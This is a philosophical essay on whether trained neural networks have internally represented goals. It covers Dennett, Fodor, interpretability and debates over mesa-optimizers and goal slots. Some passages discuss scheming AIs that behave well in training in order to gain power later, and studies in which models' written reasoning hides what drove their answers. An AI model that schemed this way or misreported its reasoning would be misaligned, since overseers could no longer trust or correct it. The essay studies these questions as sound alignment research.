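In a note to *Real Patterns*, Dennett argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power. He imagines a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its colour or lettering would matter less than what passers-by take it to mean. A researcher could test this by varying one thing at a time. However, Fodor could accept these results and still say that the sign works because people who read it form inner representations of a free lunch. The example supports explaining behaviour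 by what things mean, but it doesn't settle whether such explanations work without inner representations.

The attribution in the queen example also looks doubtful even by Dennett's standard. "It tends to move its queen out early" predicts the same queen moves as "it thinks it should get its queen out early", without attributing any attitude to the program. The second description adds something only if the program does other things that an agent with that aim would do, such as moving a pawn to clear a path for the queen. In Cummins's first version, nothing in the program favours a pawn move for that reason, so the intentional stance would predict moves that the program has no special tendency to make. "It is trying to win" does much better, because it predicts different moves in very different positions.

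Dennett accepts another consequence that a realist will find hard to believe, which is that there may be no deeper fact about which of two interpretations describes what a person really believes and wants. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret Ella's beliefs and desires differently, and both predict her behaviour well over many years. They treat different parts of what she does as noise, and they disagree about what she will do in one momentous case. If Brown turns out to be right, Jones can count the case as one more exception, just as Brown has done with his own mistakes.

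The same could happen with a trained network. Two accounts of its goal could both fit nearly everything it does but disagree about a rare, important case. An engineer might predict what the network would do in that case by studying its weights, but she would then no longer be using the intentional stance. Dennett wouldn't expect her to discover which of the two goals the network had all along.

### Desire as the function of a behaviour

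Chandler proposes a third option. He agrees with Dennett that a desire need not be an inner cause, but he wants there to be a definite fact about what a system desires. Simplified a little, his definition says that a system tacitly desires an outcome if:

- it has a trait whose function is to bring about that outcome by means of some behaviour, and
- it has no internal state whose own function is to call for that behaviour in the right circumstances.

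If it does have such a state, the desire is explicit.

One of his examples is a fungus that preys on roundworms. When a worm rubs against it, an internal signal causes it to form a loop that strangles the worm. The signal registers the worm, but nothing in the fungus stands for a dead worm or a meal. Chandler is still happy to say that the fungus wants to kill the worm and eat it. (The signal does set off the behaviour, so he must mean that it only reports the worm's presence and doesn't also function as a command.)

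This gives him an answer to Davidson's question about which of several possible reasons someone acted on. A behaviour can have many useful effects. On a common account of functions, its function is the effect that made the behaviour succeed in the past and so explains why it persists.

Chandler applies his definition to the chess program and concludes that it tacitly wants its queen out early, because its designer built it to behave that way. But he misreads Cummins's story, in which the programmer ordered the pieces to keep the queen back and the early queen moves are a side effect. By Chandler's definition, then, the program tacitly desires to hold its queen back and keeps failing to do so. The designer's remark would be false, even though it predicted the program's play well.

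The natural candidate for the function of a trained network's behaviour is whatever effect scored well in training. For Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent, that effect was reaching doors, so on Chandler's account the agent would tacitly desire a door even while walking past a blue one towards a red object.

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright says the goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can confirm with artificial lights. But the behaviour evolved because of something that varies with the light. Wright thought this was the oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks danger from predators is more likely. Light plays the same part for the plankton as redness does for the maze agent.

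If we define a network's goals by the function of its behaviour, we tie them closely to the base objective, and a network that pursues something else is merely malfunctioning. This definition may sensibly describe what training selected the behaviour for. But it doesn't help much to predict what the network will pursue when that differs from what earned the reward, which is what people who worry about mesa-objectives want to know.

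Functions can also be indefinite. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, agrees with Fodor that natural selection can't finally settle whether a frog's signal is about flies or about little dark things. He thinks that weighing benefits against drawbacks rules out many interpretations, and that no hidden fact decides among the rest. Engineers do write down their loss or reward, but throughout the maze agent's training, reaching a door and causing the computer to record a score of 1 always went together, so its history of success fits either one.

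### Fact, bias or heuristic

Okasha asks whether statements about the goals of living things are objective facts, the result of a human bias, or useful heuristics that aren't literally true. He gives different answers for different uses of the word "goal".

Philosophers who wanted goals to be objective often looked for them in behaviour. Ernest Nagel argued that a goal-directed system can reach its goal from many starting points and by many routes, and that it adjusts when disturbed. Okasha thinks attempts to define goal-directedness by such features have failed. These definitions can't easily exclude a marble that always rolls to the bottom of a bowl, or account for a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up, since its supposed goal no longer exists. In his view, a process's behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal. He thinks the most promising common feature of goal-directed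 processes is an inner representation of the goal, not necessarily conscious, that helps produce them. This is close to Fodor's position, although Okasha is not sure such representations exist in all the cases biologists have in mind.

Dennett's stance can also bias how we explain behavior. The *Portia* spider makes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when this means losing sight of it. The spider seems to scan the ground and plan its route before it sets off. But experiments indicate that it chooses each direction by a simple rule based on whether it sees horizontal lines. Okasha concludes that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires would get in the way of understanding the spider. A defender of Dennett could reply that the stance is still a quick way to guess where the spider will end up. But someone who knew the rule could also work out how to arrange lines to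 send the spider the wrong way.

Okasha is more favourable to the heuristic when evolutionary biologists treat a whole organism as an agent that is trying to survive and reproduce. This works because most of an organism's traits contribute to one overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose and describes, in Dennett's phrase, as a "real pattern" in nature. The heuristic fails when the traits conflict. An ant that carries a certain liver fluke climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite complete its life cycle but doesn't benefit the ant, so a biologist who assumed that everything the ant did served its own survival would misunderstand the behaviour.

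By this standard, there is more reason to say a network has a goal if many of its behaviours, in many situations, work towards the same end. One striking behaviour, like an early queen move, is not enough. Even then, Okasha notes, studies of behaviour can't detect any real difference there may be between having a goal and behaving in every respect as if one had it. People who study neural networks are better placed to look for one than people who study ants, since they can record every weight and activation.

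## Where a neural network could hold a goal

A complete record of a network's weights and activations is little help in finding a goal unless we know what a goal would look like in those numbers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that one kind of network contains no such thing. They wrote mainly about beliefs and connectionism, the approach to psychology that models the mind with neural networks. But they say their argument extends straightforwardly to all the other attitudes, which would include desires.

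### Propositional modularity

The argument starts from a common-sense view of beliefs and desires that Ramsey and colleagues call *propositional modularity*. On this view, beliefs and desires have meanings, help cause other attitudes and behaviour, and are functionally discrete, which means that each can come and go on its own and can have effects while others have none. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be enough to take her to the office. As with Davidson's woman at the window, perhaps only one of them moved her to act, though we ordinarily assume that the other would have done so if the first had been missing.

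In most earlier models of memory, each item was stored separately and could be used on its own. In a semantic network, for example, each remembered proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, and can check whether a particular search through memory reached it. A goal with the same property would be stored separately and would play a causal role in what the network does.

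### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, whose memory doesn't work like this. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input is a short sentence coded as 16 binary digits, eight for the subject and eight for the rest, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The training set had ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also got two new sentences right, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

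If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, network A has 68 weights and five adjustable constants called biases. Many of these 73 numbers contribute to each answer, and the network uses each of them for many answers. No part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur, so Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a role when the network judged some other sentence.

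They then trained network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Adding that sentence to a semantic network would add one node, but networks A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences corresponds to the added belief. This comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because two networks trained on identical sentences usually also differ throughout if they start from different random weights.

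Their other argument starts from the common-sense view that people who believe that dogs have fur form a natural group, about whom we can make reliable generalisations. Networks A and B both store this information, and so would countless others trained on slightly different lists. But according to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks share no feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that would support such generalisations.

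They conclude that if networks like these turn out to be the best models of human belief, then there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They don't claim that the networks are good models of belief. They also admit that a network might encode propositions discretely in some hidden way, and that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument. They leave it to critics to show that such a code is likely, though in 1990 nobody had good tools for finding one.

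### Spread out, but not idle

The philosopher Andy Clark replied that we can tell which beliefs cause an action without finding a separate part of the network for each. Under his test, which Stich reports in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the agent wouldn't have performed the action without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 wouldn't have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would still have dialled if she hadn't believed that cats have fur.

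Stich objects that Clark's test fails when an agent has a second reason that could have led to the same conclusion. In his example, a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, but suppose he thinks only of the train when he infers that the butler is lying. If he hadn't known about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and drawn the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that his belief about the train played no part in his inference. The test fails in the same way for Alice's two desires.

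Clark's test also requires us to know what the network would be like without the belief. For the belief that fish have eggs, we could compare network B with network A, but many other networks also lack that belief, and they may differ from one another in other ways.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, finds a gap earlier in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues infer that because no separate part represents a proposition, its representation plays no causal role. This follows only if a representation must be a separate part to have effects. Egan says they give no argument for that requirement, and a pattern spread over many units can still have effects.

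She adds that something can be discrete in one science without being discrete in a more basic one. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia, whether or not the structure that makes up the gene is a natural unit for biochemists. (Her example is unlucky, since biochemists can specify the mutation exactly, but her point doesn't depend on it.)

In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel claim to have a concrete counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network that stores each representation in a distributed way, but where a modeller can add or delete a single representation. A defender of the original argument could question whether the parts that behave discretely are really distributed.

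Information can be "distributed" in two senses. It can be spread across many places, as when a computer scatters a document across a disk but can still delete it without damaging any other document. It can also share its storage with other information, as in network A, where the same numbers store many propositions at once. Researchers call this superposition. Haybron (2000), in *The Causal and Explanatory Role of Information Stored in Connectionist Networks*, argues that if there is a problem with explaining a network's behaviour by selected pieces of stored information, superposition causes it, not the spreading of information across many places. This seems right, and it means that whether a piece of stored information can explain behaviour could vary from one piece to another within the same network.

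Paul Smolensky replied that networks with the same belief can share a property that we can state in terms of their weights. We can illustrate this by treating the 73 numbers in network A as the coordinates of a point in a 73-dimensional space. The points at which a network of this shape gives "Dogs have fur" an output above 0.9 form a region, and networks A and B both lie in it. Critics may feel that this only restates that both networks accept the sentence. It also doesn't identify a part of either network that someone could remove.

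By the time he answered Clark, Stich had lost confidence in the last step of the argument, from "common sense is badly wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets existed. Stich came to think that no correct theory of reference settles such cases, so it may be neither true nor false that beliefs don't exist. If a network contained nothing with all the features of a human desire, the claim that it has no desires could likewise be neither true nor false.

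### Does the argument carry over to goals?

The argument does not extend "straightforwardly" to desires. In *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, De Sousa (1991) distinguishes representations meant to match the world from those, like instructions, that a system follows to reach a different state. Network A stores only the first kind. Its training rewarded correct answers, but nothing in the network represents giving correct answers as a goal. Network A is therefore a poor model of a desire, even if it is a good model of a belief.

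The case against separate beliefs is strong because a few weights have to store many propositions, but a maze-solving network might have only one goal. That goal would not have to share weights with other goals, though it might share them with everything the network knows about mazes. If the goal never changed during training, the network could also manage with a rule for each situation, like program B in the corridor. But if each maze came with a different target, something in the network would have to vary with the target. This would more likely be in the activations than in the weights, which stay fixed while the network runs.

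### Weights or activations

A network's weights persist when nobody is running it, just as a long-standing desire, such as wanting to finish a degree, persists while a person is asleep. But if an aim exists only in how thousands of weights jointly shape behaviour, no item in the network stands for it, so it is much better described as tacitly represented than as explicitly represented.

Activations have the opposite problem. Ramsey and colleagues considered the suggestion that network A's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), which the sentence "Dogs have fur" produces in its four hidden units. They replied that beliefs last, but the network has the pattern only while it processes the relevant input. Critics then proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that the disposition lasts but said it isn't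 discrete, because the same weights underlie all of the network's dispositions.

Egan points out that this reply holds networks to a stricter standard than the one Fodor applies to people, whose dormant beliefs he treats as derivative cases. She suggests that a network's connection weights and learning history could explain its standing beliefs, while its current activations explain the beliefs that are active now. For goals, this means that a pattern of activation could meet Fodor's requirement even if it lasted only as long as the behaviour it guided. The weights would store the tendency to form that pattern.

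### Reading attitudes from a network's states

David Chalmers makes a similar distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, have mostly looked for individual concepts, for example by finding a pattern of activation that occurs when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers wants them to look for attitudes to whole propositions. Finding the concepts "harm" and "humans" in a network doesn't show whether it wants to harm humans, wants to avoid harming them or believes that someone has harmed them. Tsvetkov describes Chalmers's proposal in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, an unfinished draft.

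His proposal differs from Dennett's intentional stance because it relies largely on facts about the network's internal computation. He takes weights, roughly, to hold dispositional attitudes and activations to hold those currently active. He eventually aims for "thought logging", a running record of a network's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning the game, followed by the judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that a particular queen move will win.

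Tsvetkov raises three difficulties. The first is that a network may have all the concepts in a proposition without having the proposition. Researchers can often recover facts from activations with a probe, but the probe itself may be putting the pieces together. Chalmers's best evidence comes from a study by Feng and colleagues (2024) of language models reading sentences such as "Bob lives in Peru" and "Alice lives in Laos". The model seems to add one tag to its representations of Bob and Peru and a different tag to those of Alice and Laos. Tsvetkov compares this to filing two documents under one label, which doesn't merge them into a single document. She thinks a proposition would need a mechanism that joins the parts into one structure.

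That may be too strict. The words in a printed sentence are separate marks too, and their positions show how they go together. If later layers use the tags to determine who lives where, the tags do much of what positions do in a sentence. She makes a stronger point in a footnote, that the tagged representations include nothing for the relation "lives in". A tag that links Bob with Peru doesn't show whether he lives there, has visited or wants to go, and someone looking for goals needs to know which.

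The second difficulty is matching states with attitudes. This would be simplest if each attitude had its own direction in the space of activations, but networks often represent more features than they have neurons by letting the directions for different features overlap. One state might then fit both "I believe that Alice admires Bob" and "I desire to visit Peru". One attitude may also correspond to many states. Some researchers have found a direction that affects whether a language model refuses a request, which one could take to be the model's desire to refuse, but later work suggests that refusal involves several directions. Tsvetkov concludes that people looking only for concepts face ambiguity about the concepts, while people looking for attitudes also face ambiguity about how the concepts combine and about the attitude.

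It is unclear how much this weakens Fodor's view. He never required desires to have their own direction or any other distinctive form, because being in the "desire box" means playing a certain role. The same pattern could be part of a belief in one computation and part of a desire in another, so a researcher would have to trace how the network uses it to tell which role it plays. Overlap between directions is a serious practical problem for researchers, but the network could still keep the contents separate enough to act on them.

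The third difficulty is that a thought log might never end. If a network believes that a queen move will win, it is arguably also disposed to accept that the move will win or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could follow the "or". Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes, but Tsvetkov doubts that filtering solves the problem so easily. The problem looks less serious for goals than for beliefs. Someone who wants to post a letter doesn't thereby want to post it or burn it, so one goal doesn't produce an endless list of others.

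### Two networks with the same score

Even if a researcher found a state that stood for a goal and guided behaviour, Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, would still ask whether the goal means anything to the system itself or only to the researcher.

Her animats are simulated creatures in a world 16 by 36 units. Blocks fall towards them one at a time, drifting left or right, and an animat can step sideways. It scores by catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Each animat's network has at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, all simple on-off switches. The first generation's networks had no connections. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations through random mutation and selection for high scores, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake.

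"It tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes these animats perfectly, but Albantakis says that this may only restate the rule she used to select them. One could look for the missing inner representation by measuring

*R* = *H*(*E* : *M* | *S*),

the information that the network's internal states *M* carry about the environment *E* beyond what the sensors *S* already supply. A camera scores zero, since it merely copies its input. In a similar task, even animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits, less than one yes-or-no fact. Albantakis also stresses that *R* measures a correlation with features that the researcher has picked out, so a high score wouldn't show that the animat uses the information.

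She then compares two flawless animats. In one, signals run only forward, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the other, two hidden elements also feed back into each other. She applies integrated information theory, which assigns a system a number Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures the information about one another's past and future states that the system's parts would lose if the system were cut in two at its weakest point. The forward-only network has a Φ of zero because at least one part is unaffected by the rest, while the pair of connected hidden elements in the other network has a positive Φ. Albantakis concludes that the second animat contains a causally autonomous entity, while the first is just "a cascade of switches" with no boundary of its own.

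She treats integration as necessary but not sufficient for having goals of one's own. The integrated pair has at most three mechanisms, and she says such animats are still far from being agents with intrinsic goals. Integration also did not help with the easy task, where only six of the 13 successful strains had feedback connections. It was more common in a harder task that required more memory, and she thinks integrated networks need fewer elements than forward-only ones when the environment is complex. In principle, a forward-only network with enough elements could do any task equally well.

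A forward-only network could meet Fodor's requirement by computing a representation of a target in one layer and using it to choose a move in the next. But its Φ would be zero, so Albantakis would say that it has no goals of its own. Readers who doubt integrated information theory, which was developed as a theory of consciousness, have little reason to accept this conclusion. Even if she is right, an engineer who wants to predict what the network will do next can probably ignore Φ, since her two animats do equally well on the task.

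### Goals written in words

Many current AI systems also have goals written in readable text. A *language agent* is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, saves some of the model's output as text and includes that text in later calls. Its files might contain the sentence "Find the cheapest train to Vienna", along with a plan and notes on what it has tried. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have beliefs and desires, because the program gives certain stored sentences the causal roles that beliefs and desires have in people.

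This is close to a literal version of Fodor's picture. The sentence is a physical item with an interpretation, and the model reads it. The sentence and a note that the morning train is cheaper can together lead the model to book that train. The sentence is also stored separately, so if someone changes "Vienna" to "Prague", a competent agent will look for trains to Prague. When everything works, a written goal is an internally represented objective in all four senses.

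A Fodorian could still object that the sentence means what it does only because English speakers use it that way. The agent would then be more like a shopper following someone else's list. But the model has to turn the sentence into activations before acting on it, and training might give those activations a meaning of their own. In that case, the file would be a cause of the goal rather than the goal itself. Whether the text counts as "inside" the agent also depends on whether the agent is the language model alone or the whole program with its files.

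Like the principles on Fodor's blackboard, a written goal does nothing by itself. A language agent's disposition to follow it is in the weights. Training may also have given the agent other tendencies, stored in the same weights, such as refusing certain requests. No file mentions these tendencies, and they can override the written goal.

Many language models write out a chain of steps before they answer. Tsvetkov warns that this text is often misleading, so the goals in it may not be the ones that drive the answer. In one experiment Tsvetkov cites, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option was always the first. The models then tended to choose the first option for a new question, but didn't mention the pattern in their explanations. In another, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is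 bigger than X. The models sometimes said yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer.

These experiments show that written reasoning can leave out what influenced the model, but they tested reasons for answers rather than goals, and newer models might do better or worse. The written reasoning can still affect what the model does, because each word becomes part of the input for the next word. A sentence such as "I should check the timetable first" may lead the model to check the timetable even if it doesn't explain why the model wrote it.

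Researchers can test whether a written goal guides an agent by changing the goal, but a backup cause can hide the goal's effect. If someone deletes "Find the cheapest train" and the agent still books the cheapest train, the sentence may have had no effect. Or it may have guided the agent until it was deleted, and then a habit in the weights took over, as Alice's second desire would have done. Replacing the sentence with "Find the fastest train" is more informative if the cheapest train is slow. If the agent then books the fastest train, it is following the text, at least in that choice.

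## Whether training produces a separate, retargetable objective

A language agent has a written goal because a programmer gave it a file to store it in. Nobody adds such a file to a network's weights, so if a trained network stores its goal in a separate place, training must have created that place. Alignment researchers disagree about how likely this is. Some expect training to produce a general planner that takes a goal as input. Others expect it to produce many *contextual heuristics*, learned rules that activate in certain situations and don't refer to an overall objective. Both sides argue mostly from what training rewards and what resources each design would need, and rarely from observations of real networks.

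### When search pays

Hubinger and colleagues ask when training would produce a mesa-optimizer rather than just a set of rules. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require a mesa-optimizer, because a few simple rules are enough to play perfectly. A model that learns the right output for each input independently, like Program B in the corridor, can never be a mesa-optimizer.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" measures optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Good performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by tuning rules in advance, or the network can supply them while it runs by searching for a good action in its current situation. Engineers usually spend far more computing power on training a network than on running it, which favours tuned rules over search. Chess and Go are exceptions, since the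 best programs for those games in 2019 searched through possible moves during play, using a search procedure that engineers had built in.

A simple model shows how variety could favour search. Suppose a network will face *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies *P* bits in total, and it costs *f*(*x*) of them to produce a network that can supply *x* bits by searching. The remaining bits go into tuning rules and have to cover all *N* situations, whereas the network can apply its full *x* bits to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

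(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the *x* that makes this as large as possible. So it's worth adding another bit of search as long as it costs fewer than *N* bits of training. For example, suppose that *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*².

| Situations (*N*) | Bits per situation from tuned rules | Bits from search | Total | Total with no search |
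|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With ten situations, search adds almost nothing. With a thousand, it does all the work.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its results depend heavily on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. A thousand corridors of different lengths do have something in common if the exit is always at the right-hand end, because the rule "go right" works in all of them. The model also doesn't penalize computation at run time, though it caps how much the network can use.

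Even if the model is right, it is evidence that training produces search, not a separate goal that can be swapped out. A network that always has to find the exit could search through routes with "reach the exit" built into every step. It would be a mesa-optimizer as long as the objective was explicitly represented, but nobody could redirect it by changing one component.

### The compression argument

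Their other main argument is that search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. If solving a maze takes 10,000 left-or-right choices, listing them takes 10,000 bits. A program that can solve any maze might be a few hundred characters long, or perhaps 2,500 bits. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce the general maze-solver even though training used only one maze.

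John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, puts this more strongly. He says we can probably rule out a spread of "situationally-activated computations", because a search process with a simple objective is much more compact (quoted in Vendrov 2022, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*).

Training could favor compact solutions even if nobody designs it to. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights that can each be 0 or 1. If a planner requires particular values for 300 of them, the other 700 can be anything, so 2⁷⁰⁰ networks contain the planner. If an equally successful collection of rules requires particular values for 400, only 2⁶⁰⁰ networks contain it. Someone who picked at random among the successful networks would get the planner 2¹⁰⁰ times as often as the rules. Gradient descent doesn't pick at random, but Wentworth thinks a bias of roughly this kind explains why very large networks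 do well on new examples at all.

Wentworth also argues that training on hard problems could produce a retargetable search, one with a goal slot, even if the final goal never changed. Planners solve big problems by breaking them into smaller ones. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, you might first work out how to get to Sacramento. A planner can use the same procedure for both problems only if the procedure accepts a destination as input. Good shortcuts often carry over between problems too. For example, preferring roads that head towards the destination is useful wherever you're going.

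However, the slot in this argument holds subgoals. It might contain "Sacramento" now and "find a petrol station" in ten minutes. The process that fills the slot could still be a collection of habits, so changing the slot's contents might redirect the network for one step before the old subgoals return.

### What search costs

Vendrov objects that compactness is a human programmer's idea of simplicity. Programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and understand, but a short program can take a very long time to run. His example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It's about as short as a sorting program can be, but it needs an average of about 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten different items.

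A network can do only a fixed amount of computation each time it runs. Vendrov imagines one with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any computation used to compare options could have been used for better rules instead. Gradient descent optimizes the weights for the best results within these limits, and Vendrov doubts that it favours short descriptions strongly enough to offset the computation that search requires. He expects something more like "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", though he admits that we don't really know what kinds of program gradient descent tends to find.

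Hubinger and colleagues had already anticipated part of this. They expected a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them. They also noted that gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

Vendrov allows two exceptions. In mazes that change at random, there may be no shortcuts for rules to exploit, so search would be as efficient as rules, or nearly so. Evolution has to fit the instructions for a brain into a genome, so it favors short instructions much more strongly than gradient descent does. This difference weakens the common comparison between evolution producing human minds and training producing mesa-optimizers.

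The fixed budget also looks less restrictive for language models that write out their reasoning, since they can save intermediate results as text and read them back. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that this kind of memory would make mesa-optimization more likely. But much of the search may happen in the text rather than inside the network.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov means a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. Wentworth means anything that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution, and he says good methods spend little of their effort evaluating candidates. Vendrov replies that this definition would include procedures that calculate the answer directly, such as the standard method for solving a set of linear equations. *Searching for Search* (2022) concludes that researchers don't really know what "search" covers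 or which algorithms to expect networks to learn.

The thermostat is Vendrov's most important exception for the question of whether networks have goals. A thermostat compares the current temperature with a stored target and switches the heating on or off. It considers no alternatives, so Vendrov doesn't count it as search, and he allows that gradient descent might well produce things like it. But its target is explicit, separate and easy to change, so a system can have a goal slot without search. The maze-solver above is the opposite case. Vendrov's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that search is the default, but a much weaker reason to doubt that networks represent goals.

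### The price of a goal slot

*Orthogonality is expensive* (Millidge, 2023) discusses the drawbacks of giving an agent a separate, replaceable objective. It describes a fully separated agent with three parts: a world model that predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function that scores the predictions, and a planner that uses both to choose a plan. An engineer can replace the reward function without changing the other parts. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) aren't divided this way. They learn directly which action to take, or how good each situation is for the one reward they were trained on, so an agent that did well under that reward may do very badly under another.

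Millidge thinks engineers build agents of the second kind because they require far fewer resources. A system that can switch to any goal has to learn things that are irrelevant to its present goal, and it can't rely on shortcuts that work only for that goal. Similarly, a navigation device that can direct you anywhere needs a map of the whole country, while a commuter who only drives to the office needs to know one route.

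Belrose and Pope (2024) quote Millidge's argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* and conclude that we have good reason to think future AIs won't have separate goal slots. Millidge's conclusion is more modest. He places full separation at one end of a trade-off and says that both humans and powerful networks show "differing degrees of modularity". His argument is a reason to doubt that a network will have a slot that accepts every possible goal, but the network could still have a more limited one.

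Belrose and Pope also point out, correctly, that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained parts. But this point is about how engineers train networks, and a network trained as a whole can still develop parts. Wentworth replies that evolution selected whole organisms, which ended up very modular.

How useful a slot is probably depends on how much the goal varies during training. A network trained on a single goal gains little from being able to change it. A chatbot gets a different request in every conversation, so learning a separate rule for each possible request would be impractical. One reader of Millidge's essay suggested that models trained on large amounts of human text can pursue any goal that a person might plausibly have, which is a large but limited range. This roughly fits a trade-off like Millidge's, under which a network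 would be easy to redirect towards the kinds of goals it met in training and harder to redirect towards others.

### Clean and messy goals

Belrose and Pope take their description of the goal slot from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. But Carlsmith was describing how some people talk, and he calls it "a very open question" how much real networks resemble the description. He distinguishes between *clean* goal-directedness, in which a network's cognition divides neatly into a goal and an engine that pursues it, and *messy* goal-directedness, which emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires. In a messy system, it's hard to separate goals from skills and beliefs.

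He admits he isn't fully clear on the distinction, and he treats it as a matter of degree, related to how "sphex-ish" a system is (*Sphex* is a genus of wasps known for rigid routines). A very sphex-ish system seems to pursue a goal but stops promoting it if you change its circumstances slightly. For example, AlphaStar, a network trained to play the video game StarCraft, adapts to many situations within a game but is brittle in other ways.

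Carlsmith thinks people are somewhere in the middle. People can often work out how to do an unfamiliar task reasonably well on the first attempt, so they have some kind of planning ability that they can apply to new goals. Carlsmith expects AIs that match people across many tasks to have one too. But a lot of what people do doesn't come from planning. Someone may not want a cookie until she walks past the jar, and then reach for one without planning to. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, even though those instincts would no longer work if she switched to cryptocurrency.

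Carlsmith notes that proponents of *shard theory* emphasise the part of human behaviour that comes from locally activated heuristics and desires. Wentworth thinks compactness rules out something close to this picture for AI.

But a goal can be local and still be represented. While the woman is reaching into the jar, something in her brain may well represent the cookie and help move her hand. Fodor could count that as a desire with a causal role. She lacks a permanent "get cookies" objective that applies wherever she is. A network could likewise have many represented goals, each active only in some situations, without a single overall objective. So people who reject a central objective needn't agree with Dennett that goals can exist without being stored.

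Messiness also affects whether anyone could retarget a system. Carlsmith imagines two men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about the animals or the money but loves doing the work efficiently. They are equally strong and intelligent, but Bob will probably do the job worse, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals as well as what he wants. If a network's skills and values are mixed in this way, changing its goal could damage its competence. It would also be harder for training to change the goal alone, so a network might need many adjustments before it pursued a new goal well.

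### Three claims inside "goal realism"

Belrose and Pope care about goal slots because of an argument that training will probably produce a *schemer*, an AI that behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. The argument is that a huge variety of goals could lead an AI to scheme, while relatively few would make it behave well for other reasons. (Carlsmith relies on a looser version.) Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that networks will always memorise their training examples, because there are vastly more ways to get those examples right and everything else wrong than to get both right. But networks trained on 992 addition problems do learn to solve others.

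Belrose and Pope argue against *goal realism*, which they define as the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental, because it could justify counting goals but not behaviours. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested that we should assign equal probabilities only to the possible values of an explanatory factor, not to its effects, which would favour counting goals if they explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals is just a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network merely learns heuristics that people may or may not choose to describe as a goal.

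Their attack runs together three claims:

- The inner-cause claim: a network's goal is a state inside it that helps cause its behaviour.
- The priority claim: goals explain behaviour, and behaviour doesn't explain goals.
- The slot claim: the goal sits in its own place, apart from the machinery that pursues it.

Fodor's view requires only the inner-cause claim. Millidge's argument about resource use counts against the slot claim but not against the cookie desire, which could be an inner cause without having a slot. Wentworth makes the related point that a reductionist could reduce goals to a mechanism inside the system instead of to behaviour. Belrose and Pope mention this option in a footnote, but the rest of their essay treats reductionism and behaviour-first explanation as much the same.

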